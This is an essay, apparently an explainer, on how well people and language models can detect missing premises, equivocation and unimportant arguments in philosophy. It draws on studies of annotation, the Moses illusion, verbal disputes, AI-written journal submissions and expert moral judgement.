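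People often fail to object to a claim that is implied rather than stated. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) cites an analysis of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims when the slogans only implied them, but the same claims met immediate resistance when pilot versions stated them outright.

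Pastor and Oostdijk asked five trained annotators to look for missing premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration. At least three of them read each tweet and wrote out anything they thought was missing. Their agreement about whether anything was missing was moderate, at 0.516 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 across groups of tweets, mainly because different people annotated them.

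Even people who agree that a premise is missing may disagree about what it is. Annotators differed over a tweet expressing outrage that officials had used false data to recommend Covid vaccines for children. One added the premise that using false data this way is outrageous and calls for action, another added that manipulating the data served a political agenda of control, and a third thought nothing was missing. In an earlier study by Boltužić and Šnajder, annotators wrote down the premises that linked claims in online debates, and their answers had only 32 per cent of their words in common.

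The work was also slow. Pastor and Oostdijk estimated that a trained annotator could handle about 7.5 tweets an hour, though the tweets averaged only 29 tokens. Most annotators found more than two hours a day excruciating.

Two more people, the validators, reviewed the annotations and could choose the best one or write their own. Pastor and Oostdijk report that judging whether an annotation followed the guidelines was considerably easier than reconstructing an argument. The validators also agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with one another. This is direct evidence of a generator-verifier gap in effort, but weaker evidence of one in reliability, because the validators had seen the annotators' answers. Pastor and Oostdijk do not treat the validators' agreement as evidence that the majority was right.

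In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could recognise a missing premise by giving them a reason, a claim and two possible links between them. In one example, the reason was that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The possible links were that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do. The 173 participants chose correctly 79.8 per cent of the time on average, and those with extensive training in reasoning, logic or argumentation scored 90.9 per cent. In almost every group, familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. Training may help, but people without it make quite a few mistakes even when someone else has found the premise and offered only one alternative.

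### How well language models do

The best program that Habernal and colleagues tested got 56 per cent right, not far above guessing. Two years later a language model called BERT reached 77 per cent. But Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that it relied on patterns in the wording. It scored up to 71 per cent when given only the two links, without the reason or the claim. The word "not", for example, appeared more often in correct links. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that these patterns no longer helped. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent.

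Current models can write plausible missing premises. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, give a model a premise and a claim and tell it whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it. The model writes either one or six intermediate steps, and other software translates them into logic for a solver to test. The software treats phrases with similar enough meanings as equivalent, so "a tiger is walking" can establish that a tiger is moving. But the match works in both directions, so the software can also conclude that a moving tiger is walking, when it might be running. Even a perfect solver could confirm only that the added steps are enough to reach the answer the model was given, and the author may have relied on something else.

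In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested models on arguments from three encyclopedia articles about ethical theories. Some questions gave the model a passage and a conclusion and asked for the premises, while others gave the premises and asked for the conclusion. Another model compared the answers with reference answers. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses a reference answer or lists claims that don't match one. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and all did better at recovering premises than conclusions.

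Much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers. Models often listed too many claims, or split a reference answer into two correct halves that the grader rejected. When the prompt stated how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score for recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.49 to 0.67. Five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall when each used its best format. Kierans and colleagues chose those formats after seeing the results, so these figures are optimistic. Using a single improved format for all five models raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58.

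The low scores are therefore poor evidence that models can't reconstruct moral arguments, but the higher scores don't show that models can find hidden premises. The premises could usually be recovered from the passage. Removing the passage from questions about conclusions had little effect on scores and often raised them, which suggests that the models already knew these standard arguments. The grader agreed only moderately with a human rater, and no people took the test for comparison. The most helpful hint was the number of missing premises, which someone checking a new argument would not know.

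## Why do shifts of meaning get past careful readers?

A speaker can use an ambiguous word in an argument without equivocating. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, gives the example of a biology teacher who says that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly. A speaker would equivocate on the same word by saying that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles.

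The usual test is to read the word in one sense throughout the argument, then repeat this with each of its other senses. If every reading makes the argument invalid or a premise false, the argument fails. In the second example, a premise is false on either reading of "bat", since the animals don't have handles and cricket bats aren't mammals.

Some arguments fail this test because of an ordinary mistake. "Bats are mammals and bats have gills, so some mammals have gills" fails on both readings because bats don't have gills. To show that an argument equivocates, a critic must also show that each premise is plausible in a different sense.

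### The argument for psychological egoism

Psychological egoism is the view that people always act selfishly. A common argument for it goes like this:

1. Whenever people act, they act on their own desires.
2. Anyone who acts on her own desires acts for herself.
3. Therefore, whenever people act, they act for themselves.

"Her own desires" may mean any desires she has, or only desires for her own benefit. Suppose a woman gives up her holiday to nurse a sick friend because she wants the friend to recover. In the first sense, premise 1 is almost true by definition, but premise 2 seems false, because the woman acts on a desire she has, and it is for her friend's benefit. In the second sense, premise 2 is true, but premise 1 now means that people act only on desires for their own benefit, which is what the egoist was trying to prove.

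An egoist may reply that the woman nurses her friend for the satisfaction it gives her. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler answered that people get satisfaction from such things because they already want them. The test can't settle that dispute, but it shows that the egoist needs a further argument.

"Acts for herself" is ambiguous too. It may mean that she acts for her own benefit, or only that she pursues her own aims, whatever they are. The argument therefore has two ambiguous expressions, each with two senses and each used twice. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings, of which four hold the senses constant:

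| "Her own desires" | "For herself" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Desires she has | Pursuing her own aims | Both premises are true, but the conclusion is trivial |
| Desires she has | For her own benefit | Premise 2 seems false |
| Desires for her own benefit | Pursuing her own aims | Premise 1 assumes egoism |
| Desires for her own benefit | For her own benefit | Premise 1 assumes egoism |

On the first interpretation the argument is sound, so a checker who stopped there would pass it. But it then shows only that people pursue their own aims, which is true of saints as well. The checker also has to ask whether the argument, on that interpretation, supports the conclusion it was meant to establish.

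Each additional expression with two senses doubles the number of uniform readings, in which every expression keeps the same sense throughout. A paper with ten such expressions, each used five times, has 1,024 uniform readings and more than a thousand trillion readings in all. A reader can dismiss most of these without thinking about them. Her main difficulty is that she has to find the ambiguous expressions and their senses herself. She also has to decide which differences count as differences in meaning. For example, the entry on ambiguity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "uncle" covers both a mother's brothers and a father's brothers without being ambiguous.

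Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to show whether a word has changed meaning. Stoneham adapts an argument that socialism is mistaken because it presupposes equality between all people. Such equality is said to be impossible because individuals unavoidably differ. "Equality" could mean the same outcomes for everyone or equal treatment. Stoneham says that nobody can tell from the text alone whether this argument equivocates. If the author has reasons for both premises in the same sense, she does not equivocate, even if her reasons are bad. The critic has to find out what her reasons are, and may discover the two senses only by noticing that the reasons for one premise don't support the other.

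### Did Mill equivocate?

Once a critic has named a word and its two senses, other readers can check for the shift in a few minutes. Equivocation therefore seems hard to find but easy to confirm, although readers can still disagree about the diagnosis.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues that happiness is desirable. He says that the only proof that an object is visible is that people actually see it, and that, likewise, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring.

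If "desirable" means "able to be desired", Mill's step is valid, but it doesn't show that happiness is good. If it means "worth desiring", the conclusion is the one Mill wants, but it doesn't follow from the premise. Moore concluded that Mill had confused the two meanings.

Mill's defenders, including Everett Hall in 1949 and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord in 2001, reply that he did not intend a strict proof. Mill says in the same book that nobody can give an ordinary proof of claims about ultimate ends, and he calls desire "evidence". On this interpretation, "desirable" means "worth desiring" throughout, and the comparison with sight is about evidence. Mill's point would be that people must start from what they see to judge what is visible, and from what they desire to judge what is worth desiring. He would then not be equivocating, though a reader could still think desire is poor evidence of value.

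Readers have known for more than a century which word may shift in meaning and what its two senses are, but they still disagree about whether a passage of a few sentences equivocates. An author can also escape the charge of equivocation by adding a premise that connects the two senses, so that the original argument's flaw becomes an unstated premise.

### The Moses illusion

In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", even if they know that it was Noah. Participants had been warned that some questions might be distorted, but they still gave the expected wrong answer 52 per cent of the time. They stopped making the mistake when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

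Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, ran four experiments with 914 participants. Each person answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and could always choose the option that the question had no answer. Participants fell for between 39 and 53 per cent of the distorted questions. One experiment later tested whether they knew the relevant facts, such as who had really taken the animals onto the Ark. Even when they did, they fell for 52 per cent of the distorted questions. Offering students up to €12 for correct answers slightly reduced errors because they skipped more questions, but it did not increase the number of correct answers.

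More time helps somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) first gave participants five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then let them think for as long as they liked. Participants detected 20.4 per cent of the distorted questions at first and 35.9 per cent after thinking. They answered about 90 per cent of the normal questions correctly at both stages, so they were not simply guessing. Those who missed a distortion were also less confident in their answers than on normal questions, which suggests that a reader who feels slightly uneasy about a sentence should reread it.

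Many psychologists explain the illusion by saying that people normally settle for a "good enough" interpretation. On this account, people compare a sentence roughly with what they remember and look more closely only if the match is poor. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, so the match is good. People miss fewer distortions when a question is harder to read.

Expertise reduces the illusion but does not remove it. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (The forty-niners were looking for gold.) The students did better in their own subject, but they still missed some errors there, even when the errors were bold and underlined.

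The trivia experiments are good evidence that a reader can know the difference between two things and still miss a switch between them, but they don't measure how often philosophers do so when reading a paper. A philosopher can spend hours on an argument, reread it and discuss it with colleagues, and she has learned to be suspicious of phrases like "could have done otherwise". But her task is also harder. Remembering one fact is enough to catch the error in the question about Moses, whereas both premises of the egoist's argument are true in some sense. In a paper, the two uses of a word may also be pages apart, and the two senses are often closer to each other than Moses is to Noah.

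*Creative Argumentation*, published in 2018, tested arguments in which the term linking the premises changes meaning from one to the other. People who accepted these arguments thought they understood them, and believed the conclusions independently of the premises. Some people rejected arguments that turned on words with unrelated meanings, like "bat", but did not give ambiguity as the main reason. A checker can therefore be right to reject an argument without being able to explain what is wrong with it. According to *The Double Framing Effect of Emotive Metaphors in Argumentation*, earlier work by Ervas and colleagues found that people were especially likely to accept such arguments when the linking term was a familiar metaphor, such as "bright" for "clever", and the conclusion was plausible.

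A few researchers have applied this kind of psychology to philosophy. Fischer and Herbelot (2022), in *Experimental argument analysis*, attribute an equivocation in the argument from hallucination to a bias in how people understand words with several related senses. The argument concludes that people who hallucinate are aware of something in their minds, and that perhaps the same is true of everyone who sees. In ordinary use, "she sees a dagger" implies that there is something there for her to see. A reader may keep drawing that inference after the author has started using "sees" only to describe what the experience is like.

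Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2019) raise a doubt about a similar diagnosis of the argument from illusion, which starts from the fact that things can look different from how they are. If the argument's appeal came from a confusion about words, the appeal should fade once a reader knows about the confusion, and they ask whether it does. The diagnosis could still be right if the appeal persisted, since a person who knows that two lines are the same length may still see one as longer. But their question shows that even a diagnosis based on experiments can leave open whether the argument is any good.

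### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a method for a related problem, in which two people seem to disagree only because they use a word differently. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what "go round" means.

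Chalmers's method is to ban the suspect word and ask whether the two sides can still state a disagreement. For instance, one philosopher says that free will is possible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and another denies it. Without the words "free will", they may still disagree about whether anybody would be morally responsible in such a world. If so, their disagreement is real and they have a clearer way to state it. They may instead find that they agree about how much responsibility people would have, and differ only about how much "free will" requires.

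The method also works on an argument by a single author. The egoist's second premise, reworded without its two ambiguous expressions, might become "Anyone who does what she wants is trying to benefit herself", which is much easier to doubt. Moore and the defenders of Mill can also drop the word "desirable" and ask whether people's wanting something is evidence that it is worth wanting, which is a real question whatever Mill meant.

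Chalmers says his method is not mechanical. The people using it have to judge whether any remaining disagreement is itself verbal, and if so, they may have to ban "morally responsible" next. They also have to suspect a word before they can ban it, so the method is more useful for confirming a shift of meaning than for finding one.

Banning the disputed word also fails as a test for some of the most important words in philosophy. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether an act is right. If they ban "right", they will probably argue about what people "ought" to do. If they ban every moral word, they may agree about all the remaining facts. Chalmers thinks they still disagree but have no words left to say so. He says the same about "conscious", and treats "exist" as another hard case. When people can't state a disagreement after a ban,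 they therefore still have to decide whether the dispute was verbal or the word was too basic to replace.

Philosophers also disagree about how common verbal disputes are. Chalmers believes they affect the literature on almost every question of the form "What is X?", including "What is knowledge?" and "What is justice?", and that philosophers too rarely notice. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* counters that philosophers tend to state their views carefully, so anyone who calls one of their debates merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. Either specialists have been missing differences in meaning for a long time, or Chalmers, a very good philosopher, is seeing differences that don't matter to the debates.

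### How well language models detect equivocation

Language models seem to be worse at detecting equivocation than some other fallacies. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) tested whether models could classify fallacies using patterns that a language model had extracted. Every model did best on circular reasoning, in which the conclusion is already among the premises. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini did not detect equivocation at all. This makes sense for a method based on patterns, because a circular argument repeats itself, while an equivocal one looks just like a valid argument. But gpt-4.1-mini is a small and fairly old model, so the result doesn't show that the best current models would fail too.

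Results for fallacies in general can be misleading because recognising a bad argument and naming its fault are different skills. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) examined a small model trained to label online comments as "none" or as one of eight kinds of fallacy, which did not include equivocation. When it misclassified a fallacious comment, it chose "none" 76.9 per cent of the time and the wrong fallacy otherwise. It could usually tell the fallacies apart, but often failed to detect one at all. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better at naming fallacies, but that simpler models were often better at detecting them, probably because they read less into the sentences. An overseer needs detection most, and a model's overall score may be a poor guide to whether it can detect equivocation.

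Some benchmarks do include equivocation. In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which tests whether fallacious arguments mislead models, human annotators checked that each generated argument fitted the definition of its fallacy. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it favours examples where the shift of meaning is visible in the text. Annotators could not label Stoneham's argument about equality this way without knowing the author's reasons. They also could not give Mill's argument a label that both Moore and Mill's defenders would accept.

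## Can a checker tell an important argument from a trivial one?

An argument can be sound and still not be worth anyone's time. In *Higher Order Truths about Chmess* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this with chmess, a game he invented that is the same as chess except that the king can move two squares in any direction. He observes that there are infinitely many truths about chmess, and that they are just as hard to discover as truths about chess. If people took up the subject, they would make mistakes, correct one another, and soon publish papers about objections to each other's proofs. Some of this work might be brilliant, but Dennett cites the psychologist Donald Hebb's view that what isn't worth doing isn't worth doing well. He thinks some philosophical debates are like this.

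A checker can't tell from a proof about chmess that the proof is pointless, because the proof contains no information about how many people play the game. A computer once found a forced win in chess that takes more than two hundred moves without a capture. Chess players had a reason to care, because their rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A forced win of the same length in chmess might be just as hard to find, but nobody plays chmess.

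### What importance depends on

To judge whether an argument matters, a checker has to know what others have already said, what else would have to change if the argument is right, and whether the question is a good one.

Suppose a student who had never heard of Edmund Gettier wrote, word for word, the three-page paper on knowledge that Gettier published in 1963. The argument would be as convincing as it was then, but no journal would publish it. A checker who looked only at the text would have to give both papers the same verdict.

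Bertrand Russell published a similar story in 1948, about a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. Russell used it to show that a true belief is not always knowledge, a point philosophers had accepted since Plato. The man has a good reason to trust the clock, so readers could also have used the story against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Few people saw this until Gettier attacked the view directly. Frankfurt's story about the man who could not have acted otherwise also matters because of its consequences. Many philosophers had tried to defend moral responsibility by showing that people could have acted differently even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything. If Frankfurt is right, they did not need to show this.

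It may take decades to find out whether a question is a good one. After 1963, philosophers added conditions to the definition of knowledge, and others found counterexamples to the new definitions. In 2000 Timothy Williamson argued that nobody can analyse knowledge into belief plus further conditions. If he is right, these philosophers were searching for a definition that does not exist, even though many of their counterexamples were correct. A referee in 1975 could have checked every line of a paper in this debate without discovering this. The search may still have been worthwhile because of what it taught philosophers about luck and evidence, but the referee could not have learned that from the paper either.

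Language models seem to have particular trouble telling important arguments from trivial ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), citing work by Shin and colleagues, reports that reviews written by models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

Dennett suggests that philosophers who worry they are working on something like chmess ask whether anyone outside academic philosophy can be made to care about the answer, and whether bright undergraduates see the point. He says a "no" is only a warning sign, since some abstruse topics are well worth pursuing. He doesn't think a vote among philosophers would help, because almost every investigation is considered a waste of effort by some school of thought. Specialists also have a stake in keeping their debate going, so the people best able to find an error in a paper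 may be poor judges of whether the debate matters.

### A lone knight and a contradiction

Dennett's own essay, *Higher-order truths about chmess* (2006), prompted a sound argument that did not affect its point. He had written that a king and a lone knight cannot achieve checkmate. A few days later, the Boston Globe's chess column printed a position in which they can, and he added a footnote about it to the printed version. The position is a conclusive counterexample, and anyone who knows the rules can check it quickly. But Dennett only needed examples of truths about chess, and others would have worked just as well.

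The German logician Gottlob Frege made a flawed argument that was very influential. In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, he tried to derive arithmetic from logic alone. In 1902, while the second volume was at the printer, Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in his system. One of Frege's axioms implied that for any condition, there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. So there must be a collection of all the collections that are not members of themselves. If this collection is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove from Frege's axioms that 2 + 2 = 5 as well as that 2 + 2 = 4.

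Russell developed the theory of types to avoid the contradiction, and it is an ancestor of the formal languages that Isabelle and Lean use. In 1983 the philosopher Crispin Wright argued that Frege's derivation of arithmetic did not need the bad axiom. The derivation needs only the principle that two collections have the same number of members if and only if their members can be paired off one to one. Philosophers still disagree about whether this principle belongs to logic.

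A checker who found Russell's contradiction would be right to reject Frege's proof, but if she stopped there, she would miss most of what was valuable in it. Dennett's tests might not have helped her, since few people read Frege's book when it appeared.

### The author as evidence

Readers cannot investigate the importance of every paper they come across, so they look for signs that a paper is worth their time. In 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that the author is one of these signs. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes his argument at length.

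Schwitzgebel agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often cannot judge the details of work outside their specialty, so they also need evidence about how good a paper is likely to be. He thinks expert authorship is evidence that a paper's view deserves attention. An expert chooses her words with a feel for the subject that she may not be able to explain. If she only approves a text that a language model wrote, she may let through words she would not have chosen. He concludes that even an identical text would deserve less attention if a model wrote it, and that journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he does not object to every use of language models in philosophy.

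His argument applies especially well to importance. An expert who spends months on a question has usually read what others have written on it and has some idea of what depends on the answer. A language model will write about any question with almost no effort, so a paper from one is little evidence that the question was worth asking.

But experts also write papers for other reasons. Dennett describes young philosophers who criticize a minor overstatement by an eminent professor because it makes an easy target for a first publication. Their choice of topic is better evidence that the topic helps a career than that it is important.

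Other philosophers would judge the text alone. Peter Singer, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, asks in a column that Your Democracy reposted as *why reject the best?* what a journal loses by publishing an AI-written paper that meets its standards and discloses its origin. Graham Harman, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), says the papers he suspects AI wrote have faults that would lead him to reject a human's paper too. In one such paper, at least half the sentences were little more than lists. But he might not suspect a good AI-written paper. Singer's question also depends on reviewers being able to tell whether a paper meets the standards, which they can't do from the text alone if those standards include importance.

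Matthew Braham, replying to Schwitzgebel's argument on Daily Nous, asks whether readers should ignore a convincing AI-written explanation of why conscious experience exists. He mentions that a mathematician used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim. Other mathematicians began checking it, and Braham sees no reason for philosophers to behave differently. Kris Rhodes objects that when a paper claims to have solved a problem, readers have to decide whether to read it before they know whether the claim is true. Patrick Lin adds that philosophical questions usually have no verifiable answer, and that people using AI can produce arguments faster than others can respond to them.

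Even in mathematics, a correct proof may not be worth reading. Kenny Easwaran describes a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. Easwaran, who is reporting this second-hand, blames bad writing, which an editor could fix, rather than triviality.

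Dale Miller accepts that authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper he finds online. He thinks it matters much less who wrote the paper once a leading journal has published it. This may be true for readers, but the editor and referees have to decide whether to publish it, and referees often disagree.

Knowing who wrote a paper is also becoming harder. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026), Maximilian Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and its settings. Eli Alshanetsky worries that without a public way to verify authorship, journals that require human writing will have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches.

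In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* openly published an article that it knew Claude had mostly written. Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that the journal wanted to start a debate about scholarship and research. The journal banned AI-authored content later that month, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who submitted the article, compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor of a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic and developed some of the arguments. The article is poor evidence that an AI system can find an important question, because a human expert chose this one.

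### Ideas before and after people carry them out

The nearest experimental evidence on whether experts can recognise promising work comes from machine learning. In one study, researchers who work on language models rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had proposed them, and they gave the AI system's ideas higher scores. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas.

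They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea each, 24 from the AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up in a short paper. A group of 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers. The average scores, out of 10, were:

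| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

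The first scores also predicted the later ones poorly. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no consistent relationship. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to score somewhat lower on excitement later, with a correlation of −0.32. These figures are imprecise because there were few ideas, and disagreement among reviewers would also have weakened the correlations.

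Si and colleagues found that people who reviewed the proposals often assumed that the methods would work. Those who reviewed the papers could see the results, and noticed missing comparisons and high costs that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. One reviewer liked an AI proposal because it included a study with native speakers of different languages. The researcher who carried out the proposal had a language model judge the results instead, which a later reviewer criticised. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the AI ideas, but when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

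A philosophical argument usually involves no experiment, so someone who reads a finished paper has the whole argument and does not have to guess at missing results as the first reviewers did. The comparison works better for a proposal or an abstract, since an exciting thesis may look weak once somebody writes out the argument and considers objections. An overseer choosing among hundreds of AI-generated abstracts therefore has some reason to distrust her first impressions.

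The novelty scores may be the most relevant to philosophy, because an idea can be new whether or not it works. The AI ideas still lost about a point, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. Reviewers may have recognised similarities to earlier work more easily once they had a complete paper, but the experiment did not test this.

All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI system that proposed them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about current systems, and weaker still about philosophy. The later scores are also only the opinions of reviewers who spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review. Machine learning researchers can learn more by waiting to see whether others use a method. Philosophers can wait too, but Wright's defence of what was left of the proof came 81 years after Russell's letter to Frege.

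## Must a good judge of philosophy be able to produce it?

One view is that judging philosophy and producing it are the same skill. A reader who wants to test an argument has to think of counterexamples, other senses its words could have, and objections to its premises, just as philosophers do when they write. To assess Epicurus's argument that death is no harm, for example, a checker had to think of a premise Epicurus might have relied on and then of a case that would refute that premise.

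The opposing view is that critics have an easier job than authors, because a critic needs only one good objection and an author has to anticipate all of them. Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong, so he had to defend that claim for every possible lie. His critic Benjamin Constant needed only one case, in which a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. Someone who could never have written Kant's moral theory might easily have thought of that case.

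This is a good reason to expect that rejecting a bad argument is easier than producing a good one. But to accept an argument, the checker has to conclude that there is no good objection to it, and failing to find one is weak evidence of that unless she usually finds the objections that exist. Suppose half the arguments she reads have a serious flaw, and she never rejects a good one. If she finds 90 per cent of the flaws, an argument she accepts has a 91 per cent chance of being good. If she finds only 20 per cent, the chance is 56 per cent, only slightly higher than the 50 per cent before she read it.

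Checkers can also use objections that other people have thought of. Few philosophers would have come up with Gettier's story about the ten coins, but most of them saw when they read it that it was a strong objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief. But few readers of Russell's story about the stopped clock noticed that it refuted the same definition. Objections need checking too. When Kant was challenged with the case of a murderer looking for his victim, he replied that it would be wrong to lie even to the murderer, and a checker has to decide whether she can believe that. So someone can be a good judge of philosophy without being able to construct a theory like Kant's, but she needs a supply of good objections and the ability to recognise them.

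### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, compared how people treat an argument when they make it and when they evaluate it as someone else's. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained their choice. They then saw each problem again with a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answer and argument as someone else's, and told them they had originally given a different answer.

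A second experiment used the same trick on 174 people. The results for the disguised argument leave out everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed the trick:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |

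In the second experiment, participants also gave a quick answer to each problem before they wrote an argument for it. On the problem later used for the trick, 23 of the 164 people changed their answer while writing the argument. People whose quick answer was wrong were not significantly more likely to change it than people whose quick answer was right. People therefore showed little sign of testing their arguments as they wrote them, but they did test the same arguments a few minutes later, when they thought someone else had written them.

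Trouche and colleagues explain this with a theory by the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber, who think reasoning works best in discussion. In a conversation, starting with a weak argument is often sensible, because the other person will say what is wrong with it and the speaker can then improve it. Listeners have more reason to be careful, since a bad argument may mislead them.

On this account, whether a reader agrees with the conclusion matters more than who wrote the argument. People scrutinise an argument less when they already accept its conclusion, and authors usually accept their own conclusions. Mercier and Sperber (2019) similarly predict that respect for a speaker affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude after a given amount of effort. In a test of this prediction, people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way whether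 they trusted or distrusted the source. If the account is right, an overseer will check an AI system's argument more carefully when she dislikes its conclusion than when she already believes it.

These experiments are good evidence that people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own, but weaker evidence that they are good critics. More than 40 per cent of the participants who had been right rejected their own correct answer. Overall, 62 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 64 per cent in the second ended up with the correct answer. One of the two answers in front of them was always correct, so picking at random would have been right half the time. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* notes that the people who noticed the trick tended to be better at the logic problems, so some of the others may not have been paying much attention.

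Participants judged arguments they had been able to produce, so the results don't show whether people can judge arguments they could not have written. The problems also had correct answers, which is how the researchers knew the extra criticism was useful. If a philosopher rejects more arguments when she dislikes their conclusions, it is much harder to tell whether she is catching mistakes or being stubborn.

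### Does expertise help?

If producing philosophy and judging it were one skill, professional philosophers should be better judges than other people. Researchers have tested this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, the bystander stops it by pushing a heavy person into its path. Philosophers disagree about whether the two cases differ morally, but the order in which someone reads them presumably has no bearing on which answer is right.

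Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the scenarios affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reports that 54 per cent of philosophers rated the actions in Switch and Push the same when they read Switch first, compared with 73 per cent when they read Push first. The figures were 55 and 71 per cent for other academics, and 53 and 68 per cent for people outside universities. Judgements about Push were fairly stable, but people who had just condemned Push tended to judge Switch more harshly.

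A larger study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Across both groups, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. For Push, the difference was 0.18 standard deviations. The study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers but found no statistically significant one.

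Specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers. Of the professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. Half of the participants read a version of Push in which the bystander drops the person through a trapdoor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much.

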